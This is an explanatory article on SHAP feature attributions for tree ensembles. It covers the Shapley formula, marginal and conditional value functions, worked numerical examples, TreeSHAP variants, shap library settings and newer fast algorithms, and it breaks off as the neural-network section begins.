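# SHAP Summary Plots for Tree Ensembles and Neural Networks: How They Are Computed, How to Read Them, and What They Can Show

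## What a SHAP value measures

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. For each prediction, it assigns every input feature a number called a SHAP value. A positive value means the feature raised the prediction relative to the model's average output, and a negative value means the feature lowered it. Most readers see these values in a summary plot, which has one row per feature and, in each row, one dot per prediction. A dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value.

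In tabular data, each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is a feature with its own meaning, such as age or income. Three kinds of model are widely used on such data, and two of them consist of decision trees. A decision tree sends a row through a sequence of tests ("is age above 60?") to a leaf, which stores the tree's output as a number. A random forest contains many trees, often hundreds, and averages their outputs. Training fits each tree to a random resample of the training rows and considers only a random subset of the features for each test. Gradient-boosted trees are trained in sequence, with each new tree fitted to the error left by the earlier ones, and the model's output is the sum of the trees' outputs. In a boosted classifier, that sum is usually in log-odds, log(p/(1-p)), which a last step converts into a probability p.

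A multilayer perceptron is the most basic kind of neural network. It has layers of units, and each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights and constants.

A linear regression has one coefficient per feature, but a forest, a boosted ensemble and a multilayer perceptron do not. In these models, the effect of one feature can depend on the values of the others.

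### Dividing the gap

Suppose a model gives one patient a risk score of 60, while its average score over a group of patients is 31. SHAP starts from the average, called the base value, and divides the remaining 29 points among the patient's features.

The division is easy for a linear model. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) uses the model f = 2x₁ - 3x₂ + 4, with both features spread evenly between -1 and 1. The model's average output is 4, and its output for x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 1/3 is also 4. Each feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value minus its average, which is 0 here, so x₁ contributes 2 × 1/2 = 1 and x₂ contributes -3 × 1/3 = -1. These contributions cancel, so a prediction close to the average can still have large SHAP values.

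That method no longer works once features interact. Hiding one feature at a time and recording how far the output moves can also fail. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) give the example of the logical expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either input leaves the result at 1, because the other input guarantees it. By this test neither input has any influence, although the result depends entirely on the two of them.

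They solved this by considering every subset of the inputs, including the empty one. If both inputs are unknown, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result is 3/4. If one or both are known to be 1, the result is 1. The difference of 1/4 is split equally, so each input receives 1/8.

The rule that produces this 1/8 is the Shapley value. Put the features in some order and reveal them one at a time, starting with nothing known. At each step, note how much the expected output changes, and credit the change to the feature just revealed. Do this for every possible order, then average each feature's credits. In symbols, let N be the set of all d features, and let v(S) be the output that the model is taken to give when only the features in the set S are known. The value of feature i is

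$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what feature i adds when the features in S are already known. The fraction is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange the features ahead of it and (d - |S| - 1)! ways to arrange those behind it. With three features, the empty set has weight 1/3, each of the two single-feature sets has weight 1/6, and the pair has weight 1/3. With two features, A and B, the formula shrinks to

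$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\,[v(A)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12\,[v(A,B)-v(B)]$$

The number of sets doubles with every added feature and passes a million at twenty features. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the practical limit of exact evaluation at about twenty features. With more features, a method has to use the structure of the model or approximate the values.

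### The properties that single it out

Other averages are possible, and the argument for this one rests on a short list of properties that it alone satisfies.

Additivity means that the base value plus all the SHAP values equals the model's output for the case. This holds because the changes in any single order add up to the difference between the base value and the final output, so their averages over orders do too. Symmetry means that two features receive equal values if they add equal amounts to every set containing neither of them. The null player property means that a feature that adds nothing to any set receives zero. Consistency means that if a feature adds at least as much to every set under a new model as it did under the old one, its value must not fall.

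SHAP values are also linear, meaning that if a model is the sum of two functions, its SHAP values are the sums of the SHAP values of those functions. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) use this property in *Explainable AI for Trees* to explain an ensemble tree by tree, adding the results for boosted trees and averaging them for a forest. Lundberg and colleagues point out that there is no simple way to convert the SHAP values of a function exactly into those of a non-linear transformation of it. Explaining a classifier's log-odds and explaining its probability therefore require separate calculations, each in its own units.

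From here on, "additivity" always means that the values sum to the output. Game theorists call this property "efficiency" and often use "additivity" for linearity. The SHAP literature also uses "local accuracy" for the summing property.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies additivity, symmetry, the null player property and linearity. Sarpong and Commey sketch the reasoning, starting with a simple game that pays 1 if every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so they get zero. Players inside T are interchangeable and must share a total of 1, so each gets 1/|T|. Every game is a weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity determines each player's share in every game.

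In 1985, the economist H. Peyton Young proved the uniqueness of Shapley values in a second way, using consistency in place of linearity and the null player property. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built on Young's theorem in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. They claimed that the values are uniquely determined by additivity, consistency and a technical condition called missingness, which gives zero to any feature absent from the input, and they argued that symmetry was redundant.

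The three conditions in the 2017 paper do not imply symmetry, so it must be listed as a separate condition. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor thesis at the University of Amsterdam, shows this with a rule that adds features in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting change in output, without averaging over orders. Suppose the output is 0 with nothing known, 1 with either of two features known and 3 with both. The two features play identical roles, but the rule gives 1 to the first and 2 to the second, while the Shapley value gives each 1.5. The rule still satisfies all three conditions. The thesis also shows that the formula as printed in 2017 can break additivity. In an example with three features, one of them absent, the values sum to 1 instead of 2 because the printed weights count all three features, although only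 the two that are present share the credit. The corrected formula in the thesis counts only the features that are present. Neither error affects the Shapley value itself, which has both properties, but anyone who codes the method from the 2017 paper should use the standard formula.

### From Shapley to SHAP

Shapley studied how to divide a joint payoff among cooperating players. His later paper *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the value to a classifier's predictions, treating feature values as the players and the difference between a prediction and the expected prediction as the payoff. They also proposed estimating the result by sampling random feature orders, which avoids full enumeration. Their 2013 paper covered regression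 models too. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method and used it to connect various other explanation techniques. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee introduced the name SHAP and new ways to estimate the values, and observed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a constant plus one term per feature.

### What the model outputs when a feature is missing

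All the properties above concern the value function v, which gives an output for each set of known features. In a cooperative game, v is given, since every coalition earns an amount that can in principle be found out. A trained model, however, only gives outputs for complete rows. A perceptron needs a number at every input, and a tree that splits on age has no way to assign a branch to a patient whose age is hidden. Someone therefore has to define v by deciding what the model "outputs" when only part of the row is known.

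One way to hide features from a model is to retrain it without them. In 2009, Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained a separate model on each subset of features and compared the predictions. With d features this takes 2^d models, and the result describes how a family of models behaves, not the one model whose prediction needs explaining. In 2010, they kept the original model and averaged its output over all possible values of the hidden features, treating every value as equally likely, which gives a rare value the same weight as a common one. Later work mostly takes the values of hidden features from data, in one of two main ways.

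Marginal SHAP fills in the hidden features without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here x_S stands for the known feature values of the case under explanation, and X with the subscript S̄ stands for the remaining features, drawn at random from their overall distribution. In practice the draws come from background data, a sample of m rows b⁽¹⁾, …, b⁽ᵐ⁾, often taken from the training set. The calculation is

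$$v(S)=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\bigl(x_S,\,b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

The method replaces the features in S with the case's values in each background row, runs the model on the resulting rows, and averages the outputs. It requires only the ability to run the model.

Conditional SHAP fills in the hidden features as they are distributed among cases that share the known values:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

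With a few yes/no features, the analyst can average the model's output over the rows that match on S. With many features, or continuous ones, almost no row matches exactly, so the analyst has to estimate a distribution. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, list several attempts, including a multivariate normal distribution and an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own inputs.

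Chen and colleagues call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational", and both pairs of names are common. "Interventional" here refers to changing the model's inputs, so an interventional SHAP value for blood pressure does not estimate what would happen to a patient if a doctor lowered their blood pressure.

Marginal and conditional SHAP both start from the model's average output when no features are known, provided that they use the same reference data, and both reach the actual prediction when all features are known. They therefore divide the same difference among the features, and they divide it in the same way when the features are independent. When the features are correlated, the two versions give different outputs for sets containing only some of the features, so their SHAP values usually differ. The null player property then also has a different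 practical meaning. Marginal SHAP always gives zero to a feature that the model never uses, since overwriting it changes nothing. As Chen and colleagues explain, conditional SHAP can give such a feature credit, because its value carries information about features that the model does use. However, marginal SHAP may run the model on combinations of values that no real case has. Researchers disagree about which version to prefer.

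The founding papers use both the conditional and marginal versions. In 2013, Štrumbelj and Kononenko defined the contribution of a set of features through a conditional expectation, then computed it by assuming that features are independent, which turns it into the marginal version. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee also defined SHAP with a conditional expectation, and their general-purpose estimators replace it with a marginal one. A chart labeled "SHAP value" may therefore show either quantity. For trees, it may also show values from path-dependent TreeSHAP, which uses the training counts stored at each branch instead of background data.

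### A worked example

Ten people have two yes/no features: A, being over 60, and B, having high blood pressure. A model gives each person a risk score.

| A (over 60) | B (high blood pressure) | Number of people | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 60 |

The features go together, since eight of the ten people have both or neither. They also interact in the model, which ignores blood pressure in people of 60 or under and gives it a large effect in people over 60. The ten people serve as the background data, so the base value is their average score:

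(4 × 10 + 1 × 10 + 1 × 20 + 4 × 60) / 10 = 310 / 10 = 31

The person whose score we want to explain has A = 1 and B = 1. Their score is 60, so the gap is 60 - 31 = 29.

If only A is known, marginal SHAP sets A to 1 in all ten rows and leaves B unchanged. The five rows with B = 0 then score 20 and the five with B = 1 score 60, so the average is (5 × 20 + 5 × 60) / 10 = 40. If only B is known, marginal SHAP sets B to 1 in all ten rows and leaves A unchanged. The five rows with A = 0 then score 10 and the five with A = 1 score 60, so the average is 35.

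Conditional SHAP averages only over people who have the given feature value. Five people have A = 1. One of them scores 20 and four score 60, so the average is (20 + 240) / 5 = 52. Five people have B = 1. One of them scores 10 and four score 60, so the average is (10 + 240) / 5 = 50.

| Features known | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 31 |
| A = 1 | 40 | 52 |
| B = 1 | 35 | 50 |
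| A = 1 and B = 1 | 60 | 60 |

There are only two orders, A before B and B before A, so each SHAP value is the average of two steps. The marginal values are

- A: ½ × [(40 - 31) + (60 - 35)] = ½ × (9 + 25) = 17
- B: ½ × [(35 - 31) + (60 - 40)] = ½ × (4 + 20) = 12

and 17 + 12 = 29. The conditional values are

- A: ½ × [(52 - 31) + (60 - 50)] = ½ × (21 + 10) = 15.5
- B: ½ × [(50 - 31) + (60 - 52)] = ½ × (19 + 8) = 13.5

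and 15.5 + 13.5 = 29 again. Both sets of numbers are exact, and both satisfy additivity. They differ because of what "A is known" implies about B. In the marginal calculation, a person over 60 has high blood pressure half the time, as in the group as a whole. In the conditional calculation it is four times out of five, as among the people over 60. Learning either feature first therefore already brings in most of the effect of the other, and the two shares move closer together.

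Linearity gives a second way to check the marginal figures, because it makes each marginal SHAP value the average of ten comparisons, one between the person and each row of the background data. Four people in the background data have A = 0 and B = 0 and score 10, and comparing the person with any of them splits the 50-point difference into 30 for A and 20 for B. The comparison with the person who has A = 0 and B = 1 gives all 50 points to A, since blood pressure is the same in both. The comparison with the person who has A = 1 and B = 0 gives the whole difference of 40 to B. The difference is zero for the four people who have both features. The averages are (4 × 30 + 50) / 10 = 17 for A and (4 × 20 + 40) / 10 = 12 for B.

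SHAP values therefore depend on the choice of background data. Suppose an analyst uses only the five people with A = 0 as background. The base value falls to 10, the gap grows to 50, and the same comparisons now average (4 × 30 + 50) / 5 = 34 for A and (4 × 20) / 5 = 16 for B. A's value has doubled, although the model and the person are unchanged. Both answers are correct, but the first compares the person with the whole group and the second with its younger members. This is why Sarpong and Commey want studies to report the reference along with the values.

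The same steps give the values for everyone else in the group, with all ten people as background again.

| Person | Output minus base value | Marginal A | Marginal B | Conditional A | Conditional B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | -21 | -13 | -8 | -11.5 | -9.5 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | -21 | -23 | 2 | -30.5 | 9.5 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | -11 | 7 | -18 | 14.5 | -25.5 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 29 | 17 | 12 | 15.5 | 13.5 |

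In the marginal column, being over 60 gets 7 points for one person and 17 for another because age and blood pressure interact in the model. For the person with A = 0 and B = 1, high blood pressure gets 2 points, even though the model's score is 10 for everyone aged 60 or under, whatever their blood pressure. These points come entirely from the order in which B is revealed first. Age is still unknown then, so high blood pressure raises the expected score from 31 to 35, a gain of 4. When age is revealed first, blood pressure adds nothing, so the average over the two orders is 2.

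## Computing SHAP values for random forests and gradient-boosted trees

The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so analysts usually have to estimate a complex model's SHAP values from a sample of sets. Tree ensembles are an exception because their structure allows an exact calculation in a fraction of a second.

Linearity lets an algorithm handle each tree separately, and each tree is simple. It can output only the numbers stored in its leaves, and the leaf a row reaches depends only on the features the tree tests along the way.

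Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, used these facts in an algorithm called TreeSHAP. The brute-force alternative runs every set of known features through every tree. Let T be the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree, M the number of features (written d in the Shapley formula above) and D the depth, the largest number of tests between the top of a tree and a leaf. To compute all the SHAP values for one prediction, brute force takes a number of steps proportional to TLM2^M, written O(TLM2^M), while TreeSHAP takes O(TLD²).

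For a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10, up to 1,024 leaves per tree and 100 features, TLD² is about 100 million, while TLM2^M is about 10^38. Lundberg and colleagues reported that explaining a prediction of such a model, built with the boosted-tree library XGBoost, took 0.08 seconds. Sampling is much slower. In 2019 Lundberg and colleagues estimated that computing reasonably precise values by sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for one of their medical datasets.

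### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

The original version of TreeSHAP needs no background data. Each node of a trained tree stores the number of training rows that reached it, and the algorithm uses these counts to define v(S), the output when only the features in S are known. Starting at the top of the tree, it checks which feature each node tests. If the feature is known, it follows the branch that the case being explained would take. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights their results by the share of training rows that went down each. At a leaf, it returns the leaf's output value.

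Suppose the model in the ten-person example is a single tree that tests A (being over 60) first. The five people with A = 0 go to a leaf that stores 10. The five with A = 1 go on to a test of B (high blood pressure), which sends one of them to a leaf that stores 20 and four to a leaf that stores 60. For the person with A = 1 and B = 1, the outputs are

- nothing known: ½ × 10 + ½ × (⅕ × 20 + ⅘ × 60) = 31
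- only A known: ⅕ × 20 + ⅘ × 60 = 52
- only B known: ½ × 10 + ½ × 60 = 35
- both known: 60

The Shapley value is then ½ × [(52 - 31) + (60 - 35)] = 23 for A and ½ × [(35 - 31) + (60 - 52)] = 6 for B.

Repeating this for every set would be brute force again. The fast algorithm goes through the leaves instead and works out what each leaf contributes to all the sets together. On the path to a leaf, every feature has two numbers:

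- z applies when the feature is unknown. It is the share of training rows that take this path at the feature's tests.
- o applies when the feature is known. It is 1 if the case itself passes those tests and 0 if it does not.

The leaf's weight in v(S) is the product of these numbers, using o for the features in S and z for the others. For the leaf that stores 60, o is 1 for both A and B, while z is 1/2 for A and 4/5 for B. When only A is known, the leaf's weight is 1 × 4/5, so it contributes 60 × 4/5 = 48 of the 52 points above.

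The Shapley formula weights a set only by its size, so the algorithm need not remember individual sets. It keeps one total for each size, and two operations update these totals. EXTEND adds a feature to the path. It turns every existing set into two sets, one without the new feature and one with it, and multiplies their weights by z and o respectively. UNWIND reverses an EXTEND and so takes a feature out of the totals. For the leaf that stores 60, the totals develop as follows:

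| Step | Sets of size 0 | Sets of size 1 | Sets of size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | | |
| EXTEND with A (z = 1/2, o = 1) | 1/2 | 1 | |
| EXTEND with B (z = 4/5, o = 1) | 2/5 | 13/10 | 1 |
| UNWIND A | 4/5 | 1 | |

The algorithm uses the last row to compute A's share, because the Shapley formula sums over sets that do not contain A. With two features on the path, sizes 0 and 1 both have a Shapley weight of 1/2, so the weighted sum is ½ × 4/5 + ½ × 1 = 0.9. The leaf's contribution to A is this sum times (o - z) times the stored number, or 0.9 × ½ × 60 = 27. The leaf that stores 20 adds 1 and the leaf that stores 10 subtracts 5, so the total is again 23. For B, the three leaves contribute 9, -3 and 0, for a total of 6.

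The published algorithm includes the Shapley weights in the totals from the start, which changes the intermediate values but not the result. It also uses UNWIND when a path tests the same feature twice, removing the feature's old entry before adding a new one that combines both tests.

A path has at most D features, and unwinding one of them takes up to D steps. The algorithm unwinds every feature at every leaf, so each leaf takes up to D² steps, and an ensemble of T trees with up to L leaves each takes up to TLD² steps. Lundberg and colleagues checked their code against brute-force computation on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

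### Interventional TreeSHAP

In 2019 Lundberg and colleagues added a version that computes marginal SHAP from background data. It relies on the fact that a marginal SHAP value is the average of the values obtained by comparing the case with one background row at a time.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee, in *Understanding Shapley value explanation algorithms for trees*, describe how the algorithm compares a case with one background row. It sends both down the tree together. If a test sends both the same way, the algorithm continues down that branch, because it makes no difference which of the two supplies the feature. If the test separates them, the algorithm explores both branches. It marks the feature as coming from the case on the case's branch and from the background row on the other. When a path tests a marked feature again, the algorithm uses the value from the source it already marked.

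At each leaf, let V be the number of marked features and U the number of them that come from the case. Every feature from the case receives the leaf's stored number times

$$\frac{(U-1)!\,(V-U)!}{V!}$$

and every feature from the background row receives the stored number times

$$-\frac{U!\,(V-U-1)!}{V!}$$

Comparing the person who has A = 1 and B = 1 with one who has A = 0 and B = 0, the tree that tests A first gives

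| Leaf | A comes from | B comes from | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | case | case | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | case | background row | 10 | -10 |
| 10 | background row | not tested | -10 | 0 |
| Total | | | 30 | 20 |

This splits the 50-point difference the same way as the earlier check. Averaging over all ten people gives the marginal values, 17 for A and 12 for B. The calculation does not use the training counts.

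The algorithm adds up the credits on the way back to the top of the tree, so it does a constant amount of work at each node. One comparison therefore takes O(L) time per tree, and R background rows take O(TLR) in total. Whether this is slower than the path-dependent version depends mainly on how R compares with D². For boosted trees of depth 6, D² is 36, so the interventional version is slower even with only 100 background rows. For a forest with trees of depth 20, D² is 400, and the interventional version can be faster with the same number of rows.

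### One function, two sets of values

Marginal and conditional SHAP values depend only on the model's outputs and the data, but path-dependent values also depend on the tree's structure. A second tree, trained on the same ten people, can compute the same function as the first but test B at the top and then A on both branches.

| | A tested first | B tested first | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
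| Output with nothing known | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Output with A = 1 known | 52 | 40 | 40 | 52 |
| Output with B = 1 known | 35 | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| Output with both known | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| SHAP value of A | 23 | 9.5 | 17 | 15.5 |
| SHAP value of B | 6 | 19.5 | 12 | 13.5 |

For this person, the first tree makes age look almost four times as important as blood pressure, while the second makes blood pressure look twice as important as age. Both sets of values satisfy additivity, so checking their sums does not reveal the problem.

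The table also shows that the discrepancy arises because each tree uses the conditional output for its top feature and the marginal output for the other one. When the top feature is known, the algorithm follows the case's branch, where the counts describe only people who share that feature value. When only the lower feature is known, the algorithm weights the two branches at the top by the counts for the whole group.

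Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, describe this as an independence assumption at every split on an unknown feature. In the first tree, knowing that B = 1 should raise the chance of A = 1 from 5 in 10 to 4 in 5, but the algorithm keeps using 5 in 10. Zhou and colleagues propose training a small model at each split to estimate the missing probability.

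Training does not always favor one of the two trees, so this conflict can arise in practice. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) constructs an example in which two features divide a square into regions with outputs of 2.03, 1 and 2. Two trees compute this function exactly, each splitting on a different feature first. The two first splits are almost equally good by the usual criteria, so a small change in the data could lead to either tree. In the region with output 1, which holds 27% of the data, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the two features in opposite orders, giving them values of about -0.49 and -0.25 with one tree and about -0.29 and -0.45 with the other.

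Filom and colleagues also proved that path-dependent TreeSHAP generally estimates neither marginal nor conditional SHAP values. Marginal SHAP values for a tree depend on how much of the data lies in each cell of the grid formed by all the tree's thresholds, but the tree stores counts only for its own regions, which can be coarser. For example, the tree that tests A first never tests B among people with A = 0. Its counts therefore don't include how many of those people have high blood pressure, so the rate for the whole group, which is half, can't be calculated from them. Conditional SHAP values can change within a cell, because the exact value of one feature may carry information about another, whereas path-dependent values are constant within each cell.

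More data does not fix this. If every count in the ten-person example were a million times larger, the figures in the table would stay the same. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that path-dependent values can fail to converge to the marginal ones even as the amount of data grows without limit. If the features are independent, the two do agree in the limit.

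Averaging over many trees can reduce the effect. A forest with equal numbers of the two trees would give A 16.25 and B 12.75, which happen to be close to the marginal values. But the result depends on how often training puts each feature near the top of a tree, and the errors may not cancel.

### The Saabas method

Before TreeSHAP, the main tree-specific way to divide a single prediction among the features was an unpublished method by Saabas. It follows only the path that the case takes through the tree and credits each change in the expected output to the feature just tested. In the tree that tests A first, the expected output goes from 31 to 52 and then to 60, so A gets 21 and B gets 8. The values add up correctly, but they reflect only the order in which the tree tests the features.

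Relying on one order makes the method inconsistent, because a feature's value can fall even when the model depends on it more. Lundberg and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with two small models of disease risk, in which the four combinations of fever and cough are equally common. Model A outputs 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B adds 10 points for anyone with a cough. Because cough now matters more, the tree for model B tests it first.

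| Patient with both symptoms | Saabas, fever | Saabas, cough | SHAP, fever | SHAP, cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (tests fever first) | 20 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Model B (tests cough first) | 40 | 25 | 30 | 35 |

Cough has a larger effect in model B than in model A. Its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35, but its Saabas value drops from 40 to 25. The researchers also showed model A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, as in SHAP. This supports using Shapley values in a simple, symmetric case, but it is little evidence of how people would divide credit in a model with hundreds of trees.

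With independent features, the Saabas method's bias against features near the top of the tree grows with the tree's depth. If a model outputs 80 when three symptoms are all present and 0 otherwise, and each symptom is present half the time, the expected output for a patient with all three is 10 at the root and rises to 20, 40 and 80 as the path splits on each symptom. The Saabas method gives the symptoms 10, 20 and 40 points, although they play identical roles. SHAP gives each about 23.3. The most informative features are often near the top, because training splits on them first, so the Saabas method tends to undervalue them.

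Lundberg and colleagues proved that Saabas values equal SHAP values in one special case, an infinite ensemble of fully grown trees with yes/no features and randomly chosen splits. The trees in such an ensemble split on the features in every order equally often. Real ensembles choose their splits to fit the data and stop growing earlier.

### What the shap library computes

Most analysts compute these values with TreeExplainer, from the Python library shap. Its feature_perturbation setting determines which version runs. According to the SHAP documentation, the default has been "auto" since shap 0.47, released in March 2025 (SHAP *Release notes*, 2026). This default selects the interventional version if the analyst supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. Two analysts with the same model can therefore produce different summary plots because only one of them supplied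 background data. An analyst who wants marginal SHAP should supply background data and explicitly set the option to "interventional".

The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen background rows. However, *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) reports that the library uses only 100 rows of a larger background dataset. Release 0.52 of the library, from May 2026, logs a message when it does this. TreeExplainer can explain probabilities only with the interventional version of the method.

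Users can still run the Saabas method instead of TreeSHAP by setting approximate=True when requesting SHAP values. According to the documentation, the Saabas method puts too much weight on the lower splits. The faster algorithms described below leave little reason to use it.

### Explaining a forest on its training data

The choice of rows to explain can also distort the values, particularly in random forests. Forest software often grows trees until each leaf holds only a few training rows, so the trees partly memorize the data. A feature with many distinct values, such as a customer number, can be split in many places, and some of these splits separate high outcomes from low ones by chance.

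Chance splits on a useless feature lead a training row toward a leaf that contains the row's own outcome, and the feature gets credit for the match. Averaging over the forest does not remove this credit, because a typical resample contains about 63% of the training rows, so most trees were trained on the row and shift its prediction in the same direction. For a new row, the same splits lead to leaves with unrelated outcomes, and their effects partly cancel across trees. A summary plot of the training data can therefore rank a useless feature highly if it has many values.

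Markus Loecher described this bias in *Debiasing MDI Feature Importance and SHAP Values in Tree Ensembles* (2022) and proposed a correction that uses the rows left out of each tree's training sample. The simplest precaution is to plot SHAP values for held-out data. A forest that splits on a useless feature, such as customer numbers, still relies on it, but the plot no longer exaggerates that reliance.

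### Faster algorithms

TreeSHAP is fast for a few thousand predictions from a moderately sized model. It becomes noticeably slower with millions of rows, very deep trees or large background datasets. Researchers have improved both versions.

Two algorithms from 2022 reduced the factor D² to D for the path-dependent version. The second variant of Jilei Yang's Fast TreeSHAP does this by preparing tables in advance, and Linear TreeSHAP, by Peng Yu and colleagues, does it by treating the totals for each set size as the coefficients of a polynomial. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) removed the remaining dependence on depth in practice.

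Their method replaces the totals for each set size with an average over a probability p. Suppose each of the other features on a path is known with probability p, independently of the rest. The expected weight they give the leaf is then the product of (1 - p)z + po over these features. Averaging this product over p from 0 to 1 gives the same result as the Shapley weights. For feature A and the leaf that stores 60, the only other feature is B, with z = 4/5 and o = 1. The product is 0.8 + 0.2p, and its average is 0.9, the same number that EXTEND and UNWIND produced above.

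The product is a polynomial in p, and a standard technique called Gauss-Legendre quadrature finds the average of a polynomial from its values at a few fixed points. Eight points give an exact answer, apart from rounding, for paths with up to 16 distinct features. In the researchers' tests on longer paths, the results from eight points were still accurate to the precision of the stored numbers.

| Algorithm | Time per explained row | Main limitation |
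|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | O(TLD²) | Rounding errors in very deep trees |
| Fast TreeSHAP, second variant | O(TLD) | Preparation time grows exponentially with depth |
| Linear TreeSHAP | O(TLD) | Numerically unstable |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | O(TL) in practice | Approximate on paths with more than 16 distinct features |

Wettenstein and colleagues compared their method with XGBoost's existing TreeSHAP code on 12 models. On an ordinary processor, their method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast, with a median of 3.84. The smallest gain came from a small model that took three milliseconds with either method. For a model with 10,000 trees of depth up to 16, the time for 1,000 rows fell from 51.8 to 5.6 seconds.

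Quadrature-TreeSHAP is also more accurate for deep trees. On the hardest test model, the original TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth 32, and its values no longer added up to the model's output, while Quadrature-TreeSHAP remained stable. XGBoost (2026) adopted the new method in version 3.3.0. The shap library passes path-dependent calculations for XGBoost models to XGBoost's own code, so shap users benefit too.

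An earlier method, TreeGrad-Shap, introduced the use of quadrature on trees. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), which applies quadrature to a wider class of models, notes that all three methods evaluate the same expression when computing path-dependent SHAP values for single features. Their measured speeds on graphics processors differ because of how they are implemented. These methods make the computation faster but don't change the path-dependent value function, so the SHAP values still depend on tree structure in the same way.

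Comparing every explained row with every background row is the slowest part of computing interventional SHAP values. With n explained rows and R background rows, the original algorithm makes nR comparisons in every tree. PLTreeShap, which Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci published in 2023, processes the background data in advance, so its running time grows with n + R instead.

Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, Woodelf, takes the same approach further. At each leaf, all that matters about a row is its pattern, meaning which tests on the path it passes and which it fails. Woodelf counts the background rows with each pattern and computes the leaf's contribution for each pair of case and background patterns. It then combines the counts and contributions into a table with one entry per case pattern. To explain a row, it looks up the row's pattern at every leaf and adds up the entries.

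They tested it on two large datasets, using an XGBoost model with 100 trees of depth 6. The fraud data had about 472,000 rows to explain and 118,000 background rows. The network-intrusion data had about 3 million rows to explain and 4.9 million background rows.

| Marginal SHAP values | shap library (estimated) | PLTreeShap | Woodelf, ordinary processor | Woodelf, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
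| Fraud data | 10 days | 245 seconds | 12 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Network-intrusion data | 8 years | 44 minutes | 162 seconds | 16 seconds |

The estimates for the shap library assume that it would use all the background rows, which its 100-row limit prevents. The practical gain is much smaller for a typical plot with 100 background rows. The new algorithms can use the whole training set as background data, which removes the noise from a small sample.

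Woodelf is less suited to deep trees because the number of pattern pairs it has to consider grows as 3^D with tree depth D, from 729 at depth 6 to about 3.5 billion at depth 20. It therefore suits shallow boosted trees better than fully grown forests, and Nadel and Wettenstein say the older algorithms may be faster for very deep trees or small datasets. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) presents a version for deeper trees.

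Liu and colleagues' algorithm, FastPD, also avoids comparing every pair of rows, and it computes the marginal outputs v(S) themselves. An analyst can use these outputs to calculate SHAP values and to separate a feature's own effect from its interactions, which a single SHAP value combines. The computation it requires grows exponentially with a tree's depth and the number of features the tree uses, so FastPD too works best with shallow trees.

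Marginal SHAP needs no separate background data for one type of model. CatBoost, another library for boosted trees, by default builds trees that apply the same test at every node on a given level. The tree in the ten-person example that tests B first has this form, and its four leaves record how many people have each combination of A and B. These counts are enough to compute the marginal values of 17 and 12, although path-dependent TreeSHAP uses them to produce 9.5 and 19.5. Filom and colleagues derived a formula that computes marginal SHAP directly from such counts. Their algorithm calculates the values for every leaf once and stores them, so explaining a new row requires only a lookup in each tree.

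## Computing SHAP values for multilayer perceptrons

TreeSHAP works because each test in a tree uses a single feature, so a leaf's weight in v(S) is a product of one number per feature. Multilayer perceptrons lack this structure because each unit in the first layer usually takes a weighted sum of all the features, so its output depends on all of them together.

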